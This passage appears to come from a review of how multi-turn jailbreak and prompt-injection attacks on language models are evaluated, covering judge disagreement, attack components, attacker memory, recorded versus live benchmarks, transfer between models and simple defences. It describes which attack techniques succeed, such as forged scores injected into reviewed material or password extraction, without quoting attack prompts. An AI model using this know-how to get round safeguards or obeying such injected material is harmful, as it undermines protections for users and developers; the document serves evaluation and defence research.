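The judge that used a 1-to-5 scale was the strictest of the three. The yes-or-no judges from Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack gave similar success rates for most attacks, but for the Foot-in-the-Door attack, Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed alongside an attack may be tuned to the kind of reply that attack produces.

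However, the three judges were all the same model, GPT-4o, given different instructions, and GPT-4o was also one of the targets. The judges can share errors, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their verdicts with human labels. Instructions alone can make a considerable difference. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* found that scoring methods running on the same model differed substantially in their agreement with people. Even one model with one set of instructions is not fully consistent. When *SEMA-Auto* resubmitted replies that *X-Teaming*'s GPT-4o judge had accepted as successes, the judge confirmed 92% of them.

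Requiring unanimity also excludes some successful attacks. If each judge detects 90% of them and the errors are independent, all three detect only $0.9^3$, or 73%. The rule may especially lower the measured success rates of Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack, because their own lenient judges ended some conversations early.

### The ranking with both factors fixed

On the other three targets, the change from each attack's own judge and the larger budget to three judges and ten interactions was as follows:

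| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 44.7% | 97.5% → 40.3% | 83.7% → 34.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 59.8% | 89.9% → 59.1% | 76.6% → 39.0% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% → 17.6% | 92.5% → 28.9% | 93.1% → 22.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 67.3% | 72.3% → 63.5% | 61.0% → 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% → 19.5% | 59.8% → 17.6% | 52.2% → 18.9% |

Crescendo, the oldest of these attacks, moved from fourth place to first on all three. On GPT-5 it moved from last to second, behind X-Teaming. The original figures would have made it look obsolete. Foot-in-the-Door fell from first to fourth on Llama 3 8B.

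With 159 goals, each rate has a 95% margin of error of up to 8 points from chance alone. The relative ranking of Crescendo and *X-Teaming* is therefore uncertain on every target, but chance can't explain the gap of more than 40 points between them and Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o. The reversal also fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks on a small open model.

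Even a fixed judge may favour some attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest, for example, that attacks that confuse the target into producing incoherent text may trigger more false positives than ordinary-looking messages.

### Which components matter

Zhang and colleagues next swapped components between attacks, using GPT-4o as the only target and allowing five turns and 20 interactions. They began with Crescendo and replaced its prompt generator with those of the other four attacks. They kept the best generator and tested different ways of revising failed messages, then kept the best of those and compared the rules for advancing, retrying and stopping.

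The prompt generator mattered most. Every substitute for Crescendo's own generator lowered the ASR substantially, while the other two modules made a moderate difference. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and *X-Teaming*, are also the only two that don't plan their messages in advance. This suggests that adapting to replies helps, but the generators also differ in their instructions and examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. Testing the modules in a fixed order from one starting attack may also have missed modules that work well only in combination.

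In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a pool of different strategies. *X-Teaming* writes a new plan for each run, whereas Crescendo's runs share one plan and differ only through random sampling. The researchers kept the other modules the same for both generators and allowed up to 15 runs per goal, stopping after the first success. Crescendo reached a high ASR within the first few runs, while *X-Teaming*'s ASR rose more slowly to a similar final level.

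The similarity of messages across runs may explain this. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, opening messages from different runs against GPT-4o averaged 0.81 for Crescendo and 0.77 for *X-Teaming*. Averaged over all turns, the figures were 0.82 and 0.81. *X-Teaming*'s named strategies produced slightly more varied openings than Crescendo's one repeated plan, but the conversations as a whole were about equally alike. A tester therefore can't judge how thoroughly an attack explores a target's weaknesses by counting its strategies.

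When Zhang and colleagues combined strong components from different attacks, the result did better than the attacks it came from on 19 of 21 targets. The same test included the original attacks, which gave these results on six commercial models with up to 20 interactions, no restarts and the 1-to-5 judge:

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% |
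| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 53.5% |

A test with *X-Teaming* alone would have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look ten times as resistant as GPT-5. With Crescendo, Sonnet had a slightly higher attack success rate than GPT-5, though the difference is within the margin of error. A single attack is a weak basis for ranking targets, even with a fixed budget and judge. The rates may also reflect filters that a provider runs around its model.

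### Three explanations of a multi-turn gain

None of these experiments compares a conversation with a single message. When an attack does better over several turns, at least three mechanisms could be responsible, alone or together. The accumulated messages and replies may make the target more willing to answer the last request, the attacker may learn from refusals what to change, and each turn may simply give the attacker another try.

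The three explanations predict different results. If context matters, deleting the earlier conversation should lower the success rate of the same final message. If feedback matters, an attacker that keeps no record of its failed attempts should succeed less often with the same number of calls. If only the number of tries matters, an equal number of separate single messages should succeed just as often.

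### More tries

Many published comparisons can't rule out that multi-turn attacks succeed more often just because they get more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in one, and attributes the gain to adaptation and the gradual steering of the conversation. But if each of five independent tries had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed $1-0.65^5$, or 88%, of the time, and somewhat less often if the goals differ in difficulty. Without measuring five separate single-turn tries, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the conversation.

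More direct comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks have sometimes found that extra turns help only slightly or only in narrow cases. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attackers against another AI agent. On the hardest tasks, an attacker limited to one message, but with more room for text, reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for an attacker allowed up to three turns.

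*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that authorise payments, shows how one technique can skew an overall success rate. Across its seven attack categories and three difficulty levels, single-turn attacks succeeded in 10 of 38,204 attempts and multi-turn attacks in 130 of 36,436, about 14 times the rate. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from one category, built mostly around forged receipts. Without that category, the multi-turn rate was about twice the single-turn rate, based on 18 multi-turn and 9 single-turn successes.

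### Feedback from refusals

Novikova and colleagues tested the attacker's memory with a fixed number of calls. Their attacker discards any exchange that doesn't bring it closer to the goal, so the target's refusals don't stay in its context, but the attacker keeps a short record of what failed and why. They compared this design with three variants.

| Failed exchange | Attacker's memory of it | ASR over five runs |
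|---|---|---|
| Removed from the target's history | Short running summary | 51.1% |
| Removed from the target's history | Judge's explanation of the failure | 48.3% |
| Removed from the target's history | None | 36.1% |
| Left in the target's history | Short running summary | 35.6% |

An attacker with no memory of its failed attempts scored 15 points lower, even though it could retry as often, so the number of tries alone can't explain the difference. Passing on the judge's explanation recovered most of the loss. The last row suggests that context also matters, because an attacker with full memory did no better than one without it when the refusals stayed in the conversation.

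The figures are averages of two tests, one on GPT-4o and one on Llama 3 8B. The Llama test had only 15 tasks but counts for half of the average, so one task moves it by 3.3 points. The same model guided the attacker and decided which attacks had succeeded. The direction of the memory effect agrees with the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues.

Novikova and colleagues use this result to answer Yang and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that repeated sampling may explain most multi-turn jailbreaks. Novikova's group accepts that its own method includes repetition, since the method discards and retries about half of its messages. The group adds that one run of its attack on GPT-4o achieved 24.4% of HarmBench goals, while the best rival attack achieved 15.6% in five runs.

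That second argument depends on how well the competing attacks were working. Crescendo achieved at most 12.2% of the goals in five runs in this test, but Zhang and colleagues reported 79.3% for Crescendo on GPT-4o with only ten interactions. The two papers used different attacker models, judges and sets of goals, any of which could have contributed to the gap. Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison with repeated single-turn attempts to future work, so the most direct test of Yang's argument is still missing.

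The result also suggests a defence. A provider could keep its own record of refused exchanges and show it to the model or a monitor, even after the attacker has deleted those exchanges from the conversation.

### Accumulated context

The clearest evidence that context matters comes from experiments that change the conversation history but keep the final request. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, did this with an attack of up to seven turns. Shuffling the earlier parts of the conversation made the target less likely to comply, even though the content was the same, and cutting parts out had a similar effect. Inserting a refusal also lowered compliance, most of all when it came near the end or replaced the opening. This fits the last row of Novikova and colleagues' comparison, in which visible refusals made the attack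 less effective.

When Li and colleagues removed the conversation history and sent each message on its own, the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 94.0% to 68.5%. Context therefore contributed a good deal to this attack, but most requests still succeeded without it. Because this attack depends heavily on a consistent story, the loss may be smaller for attacks that rely less on earlier messages.

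Wei and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by asking how many of the attacker's earlier messages they could remove from an attack that had already succeeded. They took the last $k$ messages of a conversation and sent them unchanged to the target in a new chat, where it wrote fresh replies. If $v_j$ is the judge's score at turn $j$ of the original conversation and $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ the score after replaying only the last $k$ messages, the effective horizon is

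$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small permitted loss. A conversation of four attacker messages with an effective horizon of two still works without its first two messages.

On average, about half the messages were enough. For successful two-turn *X-Teaming* attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the effective horizon averaged 0.73 of the full length. In a two-turn attack it can only be 0.5 or 1, so the final message alone must have been enough in about 54% of cases. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average was 0.51, or between two and three messages. A second attack, with a trained attacker and a smaller Llama target, gave similar results.

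Wei and colleagues stress that the attacker may still have needed the removed messages to discover the later ones. An attacker can learn from two refusals how to word a third message, then use that message without the earlier exchanges. Their result therefore limits the role of accumulated context but does not establish how much feedback matters.

The averages are also harder to interpret than they look, because the method tries several lengths and accepts the shortest that works. Suppose the history made no difference and each replay had a 20% chance of success at any length. Among $T$-turn conversations with at least one successful replay, the average ratio would be

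$$\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{T} k\,(0.2)(0.8)^{k-1}}{1-0.8^{T}},$$

which is 0.72 for two turns and 0.51 for five, almost exactly what Wei and colleagues measured for *X-Teaming*. The same numbers could thus arise because attacks need about half their history or because they need none and succeed at random. Replaying each length many times would distinguish the two, and Wei and colleagues themselves mention repeated replays as a way to make the estimates more robust.

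In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote successful human conversations as single messages in three formats. Counting the best result of the three raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 71.5% to 89.0%. Individual formats gave mixed results, and all three did worse than the original conversations on Llama 3 70B.

Context can also make a model more careful. *DailySafe* (2026) tested current models on everyday hazards without an attacker. In one case, a user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request, the images and the model's earlier replies are identical in both versions. Across 60 such pairs, each run three times, Claude Opus 5.5 let the user proceed in 3.3% of trials when the earlier message implied a danger and in 73.3% when it didn't. For GPT-6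 Sol, the figures were 17.2% and 85.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 also classified the replies, including its own, but the differences are too large for occasional misclassification to explain. These models use what a user told them earlier, so a longer conversation can give a target more evidence that a request is dangerous.

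## Recorded conversations compared with live attackers

A recorded benchmark sends every target the same prepared messages in the same order, whatever the target replies. In a live benchmark, an attacker generates new messages for each target during the test. Some recorded sets, such as the 537 conversations in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, contain attacks by people. *MultiBreak*, from May 2026, is a much larger recorded set, written mostly by models. Jain and colleagues used live attackers in Security Arena, the benchmark they built for *Adaptive Adversaries*. They also saved successful attacks and replayed them against other targets, which allows a direct comparison of the two designs.

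### What each design gains and loses

| | Recorded conversations | Live attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing one more target | Calls to the target and the judge | The same, plus an attacker model that starts its search again |
| Repeatability | The messages stay the same and only the replies vary | Messages and replies both vary |
| Leakage into training data | Developers can train on the messages themselves | The messages are new, but the goals and success rules can leak |
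| Fairness to a new target | The attacks suit the targets used to develop them | The attacks adapt to each target, but the attacker may handle some targets better than others |

The main test by Jain and colleagues took about 26,400 model calls for 945 rollouts, or 28 per rollout, and half of those calls went to the attackers. Replaying saved attacks took about seven calls per run, partly because the replayed attacks were chosen from those that had already worked and a run ended at the first success. A large recorded benchmark can still require many calls. One pass through *MultiBreak*, which has 10,389 conversations of two to six messages each, takes between 21,000 and 62,000 calls to the target.

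Live results can also change after the test, even with every transcript saved. Jain and colleagues reported success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for their three targets in a conference abstract, and 7.9% to 16.8% in the later version of the paper. The difference amounts to 13 rollouts, the same number that had stopped early on an event that the final success rule doesn't count. Nobody knows how those 13 would have continued, but if all had succeeded, the overall rate would be 12.8% instead of 11.4%.

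Leakage mainly threatens recorded sets, because a developer can train a model on published attacks, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) keep the attack messages in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* secret, partly for this reason. Their test is single-turn and covers eight open models, three of which gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to the same requests in plain form. One explanation they consider is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. If so, secrecy can keep a model from being trained on an attack's exact wording, but not from recognizing a well-known technique. The messages are also harder to keep secret when testing a commercial model, because the tester has to send them to the provider.

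*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the classifier Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The published prompts may have leaked into the classifier's training data, but the new prompts also hid their intent in context, while many of the published ones were openly harmful. The comparison can't separate these two possible causes of the drop.

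Live attackers don't remove the problem entirely. Jain and colleagues released their tasks, scoring rules and transcripts, so a developer could train a model to do well on those tasks against any attacker.

### How MultiBreak selected its conversations

*MultiBreak* took its goals from public lists, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Merging the lists and removing near-duplicates left 3,010 goals, including only 125 of AdvBench's 520 requests. It also collected 2,201 multi-turn attacks from earlier datasets, keeping those that had worked against several commercial models, and used them to train three open models to write attacks.

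The trained models wrote conversations of two to six attacker messages for each goal, without seeing any replies. Four small open models then served as targets, and two models, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, judged the results. Each conversation $q$ therefore received eight verdicts, and its score was the share that were successes,

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{2} v_{ij}(q),$$

where $v_{ij}(q)$ is 1 if judge $j$ counted the attack on target $i$ as a success and 0 otherwise. A conversation needed a score of at least 0.75, or six of the eight verdicts. It also had to stay close in meaning to the original goal.

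If a conversation fell short but its verdicts differed, another model rewrote it and the program tested it again. The threshold was a standard deviation of 0.2, and one differing verdict out of eight gives about 0.33, so any partial success qualified for rewriting. Accepted conversations were added to the training data, and the attack-writing models were trained again before attempting the remaining goals.

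The final set covers 2,665 of the 3,010 goals. For most of the missing 345, presumably no attack passed the filter, so the benchmark leaves out many of the requests that its attackers found hardest. The selection also raised the share of high-risk advice, such as medical, legal or financial guidance, from 8% of the goals to 25% of the final conversations, and lowered the share of fraud from 20% to 9%.

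With Llama Guard as the judge, attacks in the initial collection succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 10.8% of the time, while those in the finished benchmark succeeded 68.2% of the time. The higher figure describes attacks chosen because they work, so it does not estimate how often a typical attack on one of these goals would succeed.

### Success rates under two judges

*MultiBreak* reports results for three open models and two small commercial ones. Each try sends the whole scripted conversation once.

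| Target | One try, Llama Guard | One try, GPT-4o-mini | Ten tries, Llama Guard | Ten tries, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 96.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 88.4% | 93.2% |

With one try, the DeepSeek model is the most vulnerable of the five according to the Llama Guard judge and the least vulnerable according to the GPT-4o-mini judge. A check against human labels suggests that neither judge is consistently more accurate. People agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of the DeepSeek replies and with the GPT judge on only 13%. On GPT-4.1-mini's replies, they agreed with the GPT judge on 91% and with Llama Guard on 79%. Sending every target the same messages therefore doesn't make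 the comparison fair if the judge is more accurate on one target's replies than on another's.

The benchmark's lead over older recorded sets also depends on the judge. *MultiBreak*'s headline result is a 54.0-point lead over the next-best dataset in success rate on the DeepSeek model, with Llama Guard as the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the lead is 3.1 points. Both judges had also helped select *MultiBreak*'s conversations, which may have favoured attacks whose replies they tend to misclassify. When two newer judges scored the results, an older dataset did slightly better than *MultiBreak* on Llama 3.1 8B.

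*MultiBreak* also compares its conversations with two live attacks, using Llama Guard and a single attempt per goal. On GPT-4.1-mini, the recorded conversations succeeded 71.0% of the time, *X-Teaming* 49.9% and ActorAttack, another name for ActorBreaker, 38.0%. The live attacks had only one attempt, whereas each recorded conversation had already passed tests on several models, in some cases after rewriting, so the result doesn't show that recorded attacks are stronger. A fair comparison would count that earlier testing and rewriting as part of the attack effort.

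### Scripts that do not fit the replies

Like any planned sequence, a recorded conversation can refer to something the target never wrote. *MultiBreak*'s rewriting step probably made this more common, because it encouraged references to earlier turns. According to *MultiBreak*, Llama 3.1 tends to refuse briefly and end the exchange, while GPT-4.1-mini often keeps talking after a warning.

A model's ratings of how naturally the conversations flowed show a similar difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, *MultiBreak*'s conversations averaged 0.95 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 with Llama 3.1, while the live ActorAttack's averaged 0.88 and 0.76. Part of Llama's apparent resistance could therefore come from scripts that no longer made sense, which a live attacker could have adjusted. The ratings are rough, however, since conversations built from fixed templates scored highest on both targets.

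### One message compared with several

*MultiBreak* compared its multi-turn conversations with single-turn attacks on the same goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of turns. The largest reported increase was in the five harm categories with the lowest single-turn success rates, where six-turn conversations raised the rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

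This comparison favours the longer attacks in several ways. A different program wrote the single-turn messages, and the multi-turn conversations had passed a filter for success. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-turn rates also makes a rise more likely, because some of those rates were probably low by chance.

*MultiBreak* reports a smaller experiment that avoids some of these problems. The trained models wrote new conversations for 50 goals unlike those in their training data, and the paper does not mention keeping only the conversations that succeeded.

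| Target | Plain request, one turn | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains are modest, and a rate of 8.0% on 50 requests is only four successes. Going beyond six turns made little consistent difference. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, attacks on some of the 15 commercial models succeeded less often over several turns than in a single turn.

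### Security Arena

Security Arena tests whether a model can carry out a task while an attacker controls some of the material it reads. Of its 21 tasks, 11 involve instructions hidden in that material and six involve leaking private data. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target, with five rollouts for every combination of task, attacker and target. This made 945 rollouts of up to 15 turns each.

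The target starts afresh on every turn, while the attacker receives its own earlier messages, the target's replies and feedback from the scoring rule. "Multi-turn" therefore describes the attacker's search rather than a continuing conversation, and the main test can't measure gradual attacks such as Crescendo. The feedback also gives the attacker information that a real attacker might not have.

After 15 turns, the success rate was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, compared with between 0 and 1% after the first turn. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. Across all three targets, the rate was 5.1% after five turns, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after 15. It was still rising when the test ended, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

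The choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of target:

| Attacker | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

As an attacker, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of all its rollouts and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. If GPT-5.4 had been the only attacker, GPT-5.4 and Gemini would have had identical scores as targets.

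Jain and colleagues report that the three attackers combined produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best attacker alone, with three times as many rollouts. No two attackers wrote exactly the same message, so the combined totals are just the sums of the three attackers' counts. The number of tasks on which an attack succeeded is more informative. Against Opus, the best single attacker succeeded on seven tasks, and the three combined also succeeded on seven. Combining them raised the number from eight to nine against GPT-5.4 and from nine to 12 against Gemini.

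The results here also depend on how success is defined. Counting a forbidden string anywhere in the output, even inside a refusal, raises the number of successes from 108 to 152. It also reverses the order of Opus and GPT-5.4, with rates of 15.2% and 10.8%. In some of the extra cases, the target only repeats strings that the attacker supplied. A stricter rule for the code-review task, which excludes approvals where the target appears to have repaired the faulty code, leaves 97 successes.

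Jain and colleagues used two GPT models to calibrate the tasks, aiming for success rates of 30 to 70% when one model played both sides. The overall rates therefore partly reflect the difficulty the researchers chose, and using GPT models may have affected which weaknesses the tasks reveal.

### What the attacker and the target remember

The experiment on the attacker's memory used three tasks, two attackers and two targets. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 rollouts with memory and in none of 36 without it. Memory helped Opus much more than GPT-5.4, since Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes. In two of the successes, the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves 11 successes with memory and none without. Because the sample is small, the true success rate without memory could be as high as about 10%.

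When the target could remember earlier attempts, the success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. Nearly all of that fall came from one of the three tasks:

| Task | Target forgets | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting action items from meeting notes | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Keeping an earlier user's password secret | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Deciding whether to accept a research paper | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

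Memory protected the targets on the first task but made little or no difference on the other two. A general claim that memory makes models safer would be based mostly on 18 pairs of rollouts about meeting notes.

The attackers in this comparison had instructions written for a target with no memory of earlier turns. Instructions written for a continuing dialogue succeeded in 14.8% of rollouts against a target with memory, but in only 3.7% against one without it. A target can therefore look safer when the attacker's instructions make the wrong assumption about its memory.

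### Replaying successful attacks on other targets

For the replay test, Jain and colleagues chose 62 successful rollouts that had complete records and met a conservative success rule. They sent each saved sequence of messages three times to each of the three targets, starting a fresh session for every message. A run ended at the first success or when the messages ran out.

On the target that the attack had originally beaten, 125 of 186 runs succeeded (67.2%). On the other targets, 44 of 372 did (11.8%). The failures on the original target show that some attacks had depended on a lucky reply. The results for each pair vary greatly:

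| Attack developed against | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked just as well on Gemini, but those developed against Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. The 11.8% average depends heavily on the Gemini attacks, which make up 38 of the 62 sequences. Giving the six pairs of different models equal weight would raise the average to 17.5%.

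*SoK* defines a transfer ratio, $\gamma = \eta/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an attack's success rate on the original target and $\eta$ is its rate on the new one. Across the whole replay test, $\gamma$ is 0.18. *MultiBreak* found much better transfer when it developed 880 conversations against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and then used them on GPT-5. As judged by Llama Guard, the conversations succeeded 36.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 32.4% on GPT-5, a ratio of 0.89. Both are OpenAI models, so they may have similar weaknesses.

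With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rates were 53.5% and 54.9%, a ratio above 1. But with the same judge, CoSafe, an older recorded set, had a success rate of 51.9% on GPT-5, compared with 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge. If a judge produces false positives on every target, an attack will seem to transfer even when it doesn't.

Replay can understate the weakness of a new target because it only tries messages that worked on an earlier one. In the main test, attackers succeeded eight times against Gemini on the task of deciding on a research paper, and never against Opus or GPT-5.4. A benchmark recorded from successful attacks on those two models would have contained no attack for that task, so it would not have revealed Gemini's weakness. In a later live test, an attacker succeeded against Gemini on the same task in 47 of 60 rollouts.

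A saved attack also ends at the point where the original target complied. If a new target needs two more messages, a live attacker can write them, but a replay has none left and fails. The mismatch between the saved attack and the new target would probably be worse in a persistent session, because the saved messages would refer to another model's replies. The replay by Jain and colleagues avoided this problem because it used fresh sessions.

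*MultiBreak* partly solves the problem by including only conversations that worked on several models, which makes the attacks less specific to one target. This filter also tends to remove attacks that exploit a weakness found in only one model, so a target with an unusual weakness could still score well.

A replayed attack that succeeds is still evidence of a real failure, so recorded attacks are well suited to checking whether a developer has fixed a known weakness. If replayed attacks rarely succeed against a new model, that is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

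### Opposite weaknesses behind similar totals

Attacks in Security Arena succeeded least often against Opus overall, but Opus did worst of the three targets on one task. A coding assistant's instructions contain a password from an earlier user's session, and the attacker tries to make the assistant reveal it. Gemini was weakest on the research-paper task, in which the assistant must apply a score threshold to a submission. The attacker controls the authors' response to the reviews and can add forged scores or claim authority to change the decision.

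| Task and test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, main test | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Password, follow-up with three attackers | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Password, follow-up with Opus as attacker | 38 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Research paper, main test | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Research paper, follow-up with three attackers | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
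| Research paper, follow-up with Opus as attacker | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The main test had only five rollouts for each combination of task, attacker and target. No successes in five is compatible with a true rate of up to 43%, so the result for any single combination is very weak evidence. Jain and colleagues chose the follow-up tasks after seeing the first results, which tends to select differences that chance has exaggerated, but the new rollouts confirmed both large differences. The evidence for a third difference was weaker. Attacks on a home-automation task had succeeded in two of 15 rollouts against GPT-5.4 and in none against the other targets. In the follow-up, they succeeded in four of 60 against GPT-5.4 and one of 60 against Gemini.

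The follow-ups establish these weaknesses for two particular tasks, but they don't show that Opus is generally worse at keeping secrets. On the other five data-leak tasks in the main test, attacks on Opus succeeded in one of 75 rollouts.

### The effect of one added paragraph

A developer can sometimes reduce a weakness by changing the target's instructions. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the target to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. They tested it on six tasks with Opus as a live attacker, which had 15 turns to find a way around the new paragraph. A recorded attack could not have adapted to the change.

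The overall success rate fell from 40.7% (110 of 270 rollouts) to 25.9% (70 of 270). Successes fell from 13 in 45 to none on the research-paper task, and from 10 in 45 to none on a task in which the attacker poses as a game master to get free goods. The password task stayed at 18 in 45. This is unsurprising, because the paragraph is about which information to trust, not which to reveal. The smaller reductions on the other three tasks could be due to chance.

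The paragraph mainly helped Gemini. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 58 of 90 rollouts without the paragraph and 27 with it. For GPT-5.4 the count fell from 28 to 24, and for Opus from 24 to 19. Gemini looked about twice as vulnerable as either of the others on these tasks without the paragraph, but was nearly level with GPT-5.4 once it was added. A ranking of models can therefore depend on instructions that a developer could easily change.

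Such a paragraph might also lead a model to reject genuine corrections. In a check with ordinary requests, a judge rated 22 of 30 replies helpful without it and 23 of 30 with it. That rules out a drastic loss of helpfulness, but the check covered only ten topics.

An open competition on the same 21 tasks gave further evidence that a target's security depends on more than the underlying model. Every team used gpt-oss-20b and wrote its own instructions and software around it, for attack or defence. Across 17,584 scored rollouts of up to ten turns, attackers succeeded between 5.7% and 32.2% of the time, depending on the defence. They succeeded 29.6% of the time against the organisers' baseline defence. One team reduced this to 8.5% while passing all of its 139 checks on ordinary requests, with retries allowed. Those checks used a separate set of development tasks, possibly with earlier versions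 of the team's software, so they don't prove that the final defence was equally helpful.

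## Side-by-side tests of commercial models

Some comparisons cover more commercial models or many more goals than Security Arena. They usually report one or two percentages per model, which are easy to turn into a ranking. In May 2026, Nicholas Conley and Amy Chang of Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, published a comparison of 15 closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files.

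### Cisco's 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. In a separate multi-turn test, an attacker that could adapt to the replies made 6,986 attacks, which Cisco groups into 1,456 conversations. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured per prompt in the single-prompt test and per attack in the multi-turn test.

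| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
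| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Amazon's third model, Nova Lite, also had a much lower ASR in the multi-turn test (28.87%) than on single prompts (63.61%). The other six models, four from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%.

Cisco concludes that a low attack success rate on single prompts does not reliably predict a low rate under multi-turn attack. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same rate on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5.

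The attacker used five families of strategy. Averaged over all 15 models, each family's success rate fell between 20.04% and 29.89%. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of strategy, although the contrast is partly due to comparing averages for strategies and extremes for models. Cisco's version of Crescendo had the lowest average, but Crescendo was among the strongest attacks in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so programs with the same name can evidently perform very differently.

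The highest attack success rate, 88%, covers every category of harm in the multi-turn test and belongs to one configuration of one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. News coverage sometimes misrepresented this figure, as in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, where the headline adds that attack success rates "hit 88%" and so suggests that the figure is specific to bioweapon queries.

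### Different goals in the two tests

In the table, the ASR against GPT-5.4 is 2.74% in one test and 24.68% in the test with more turns. Cisco's report does not say whether both tests used the same goals, so the extra turns can't be assumed to have caused the difference.

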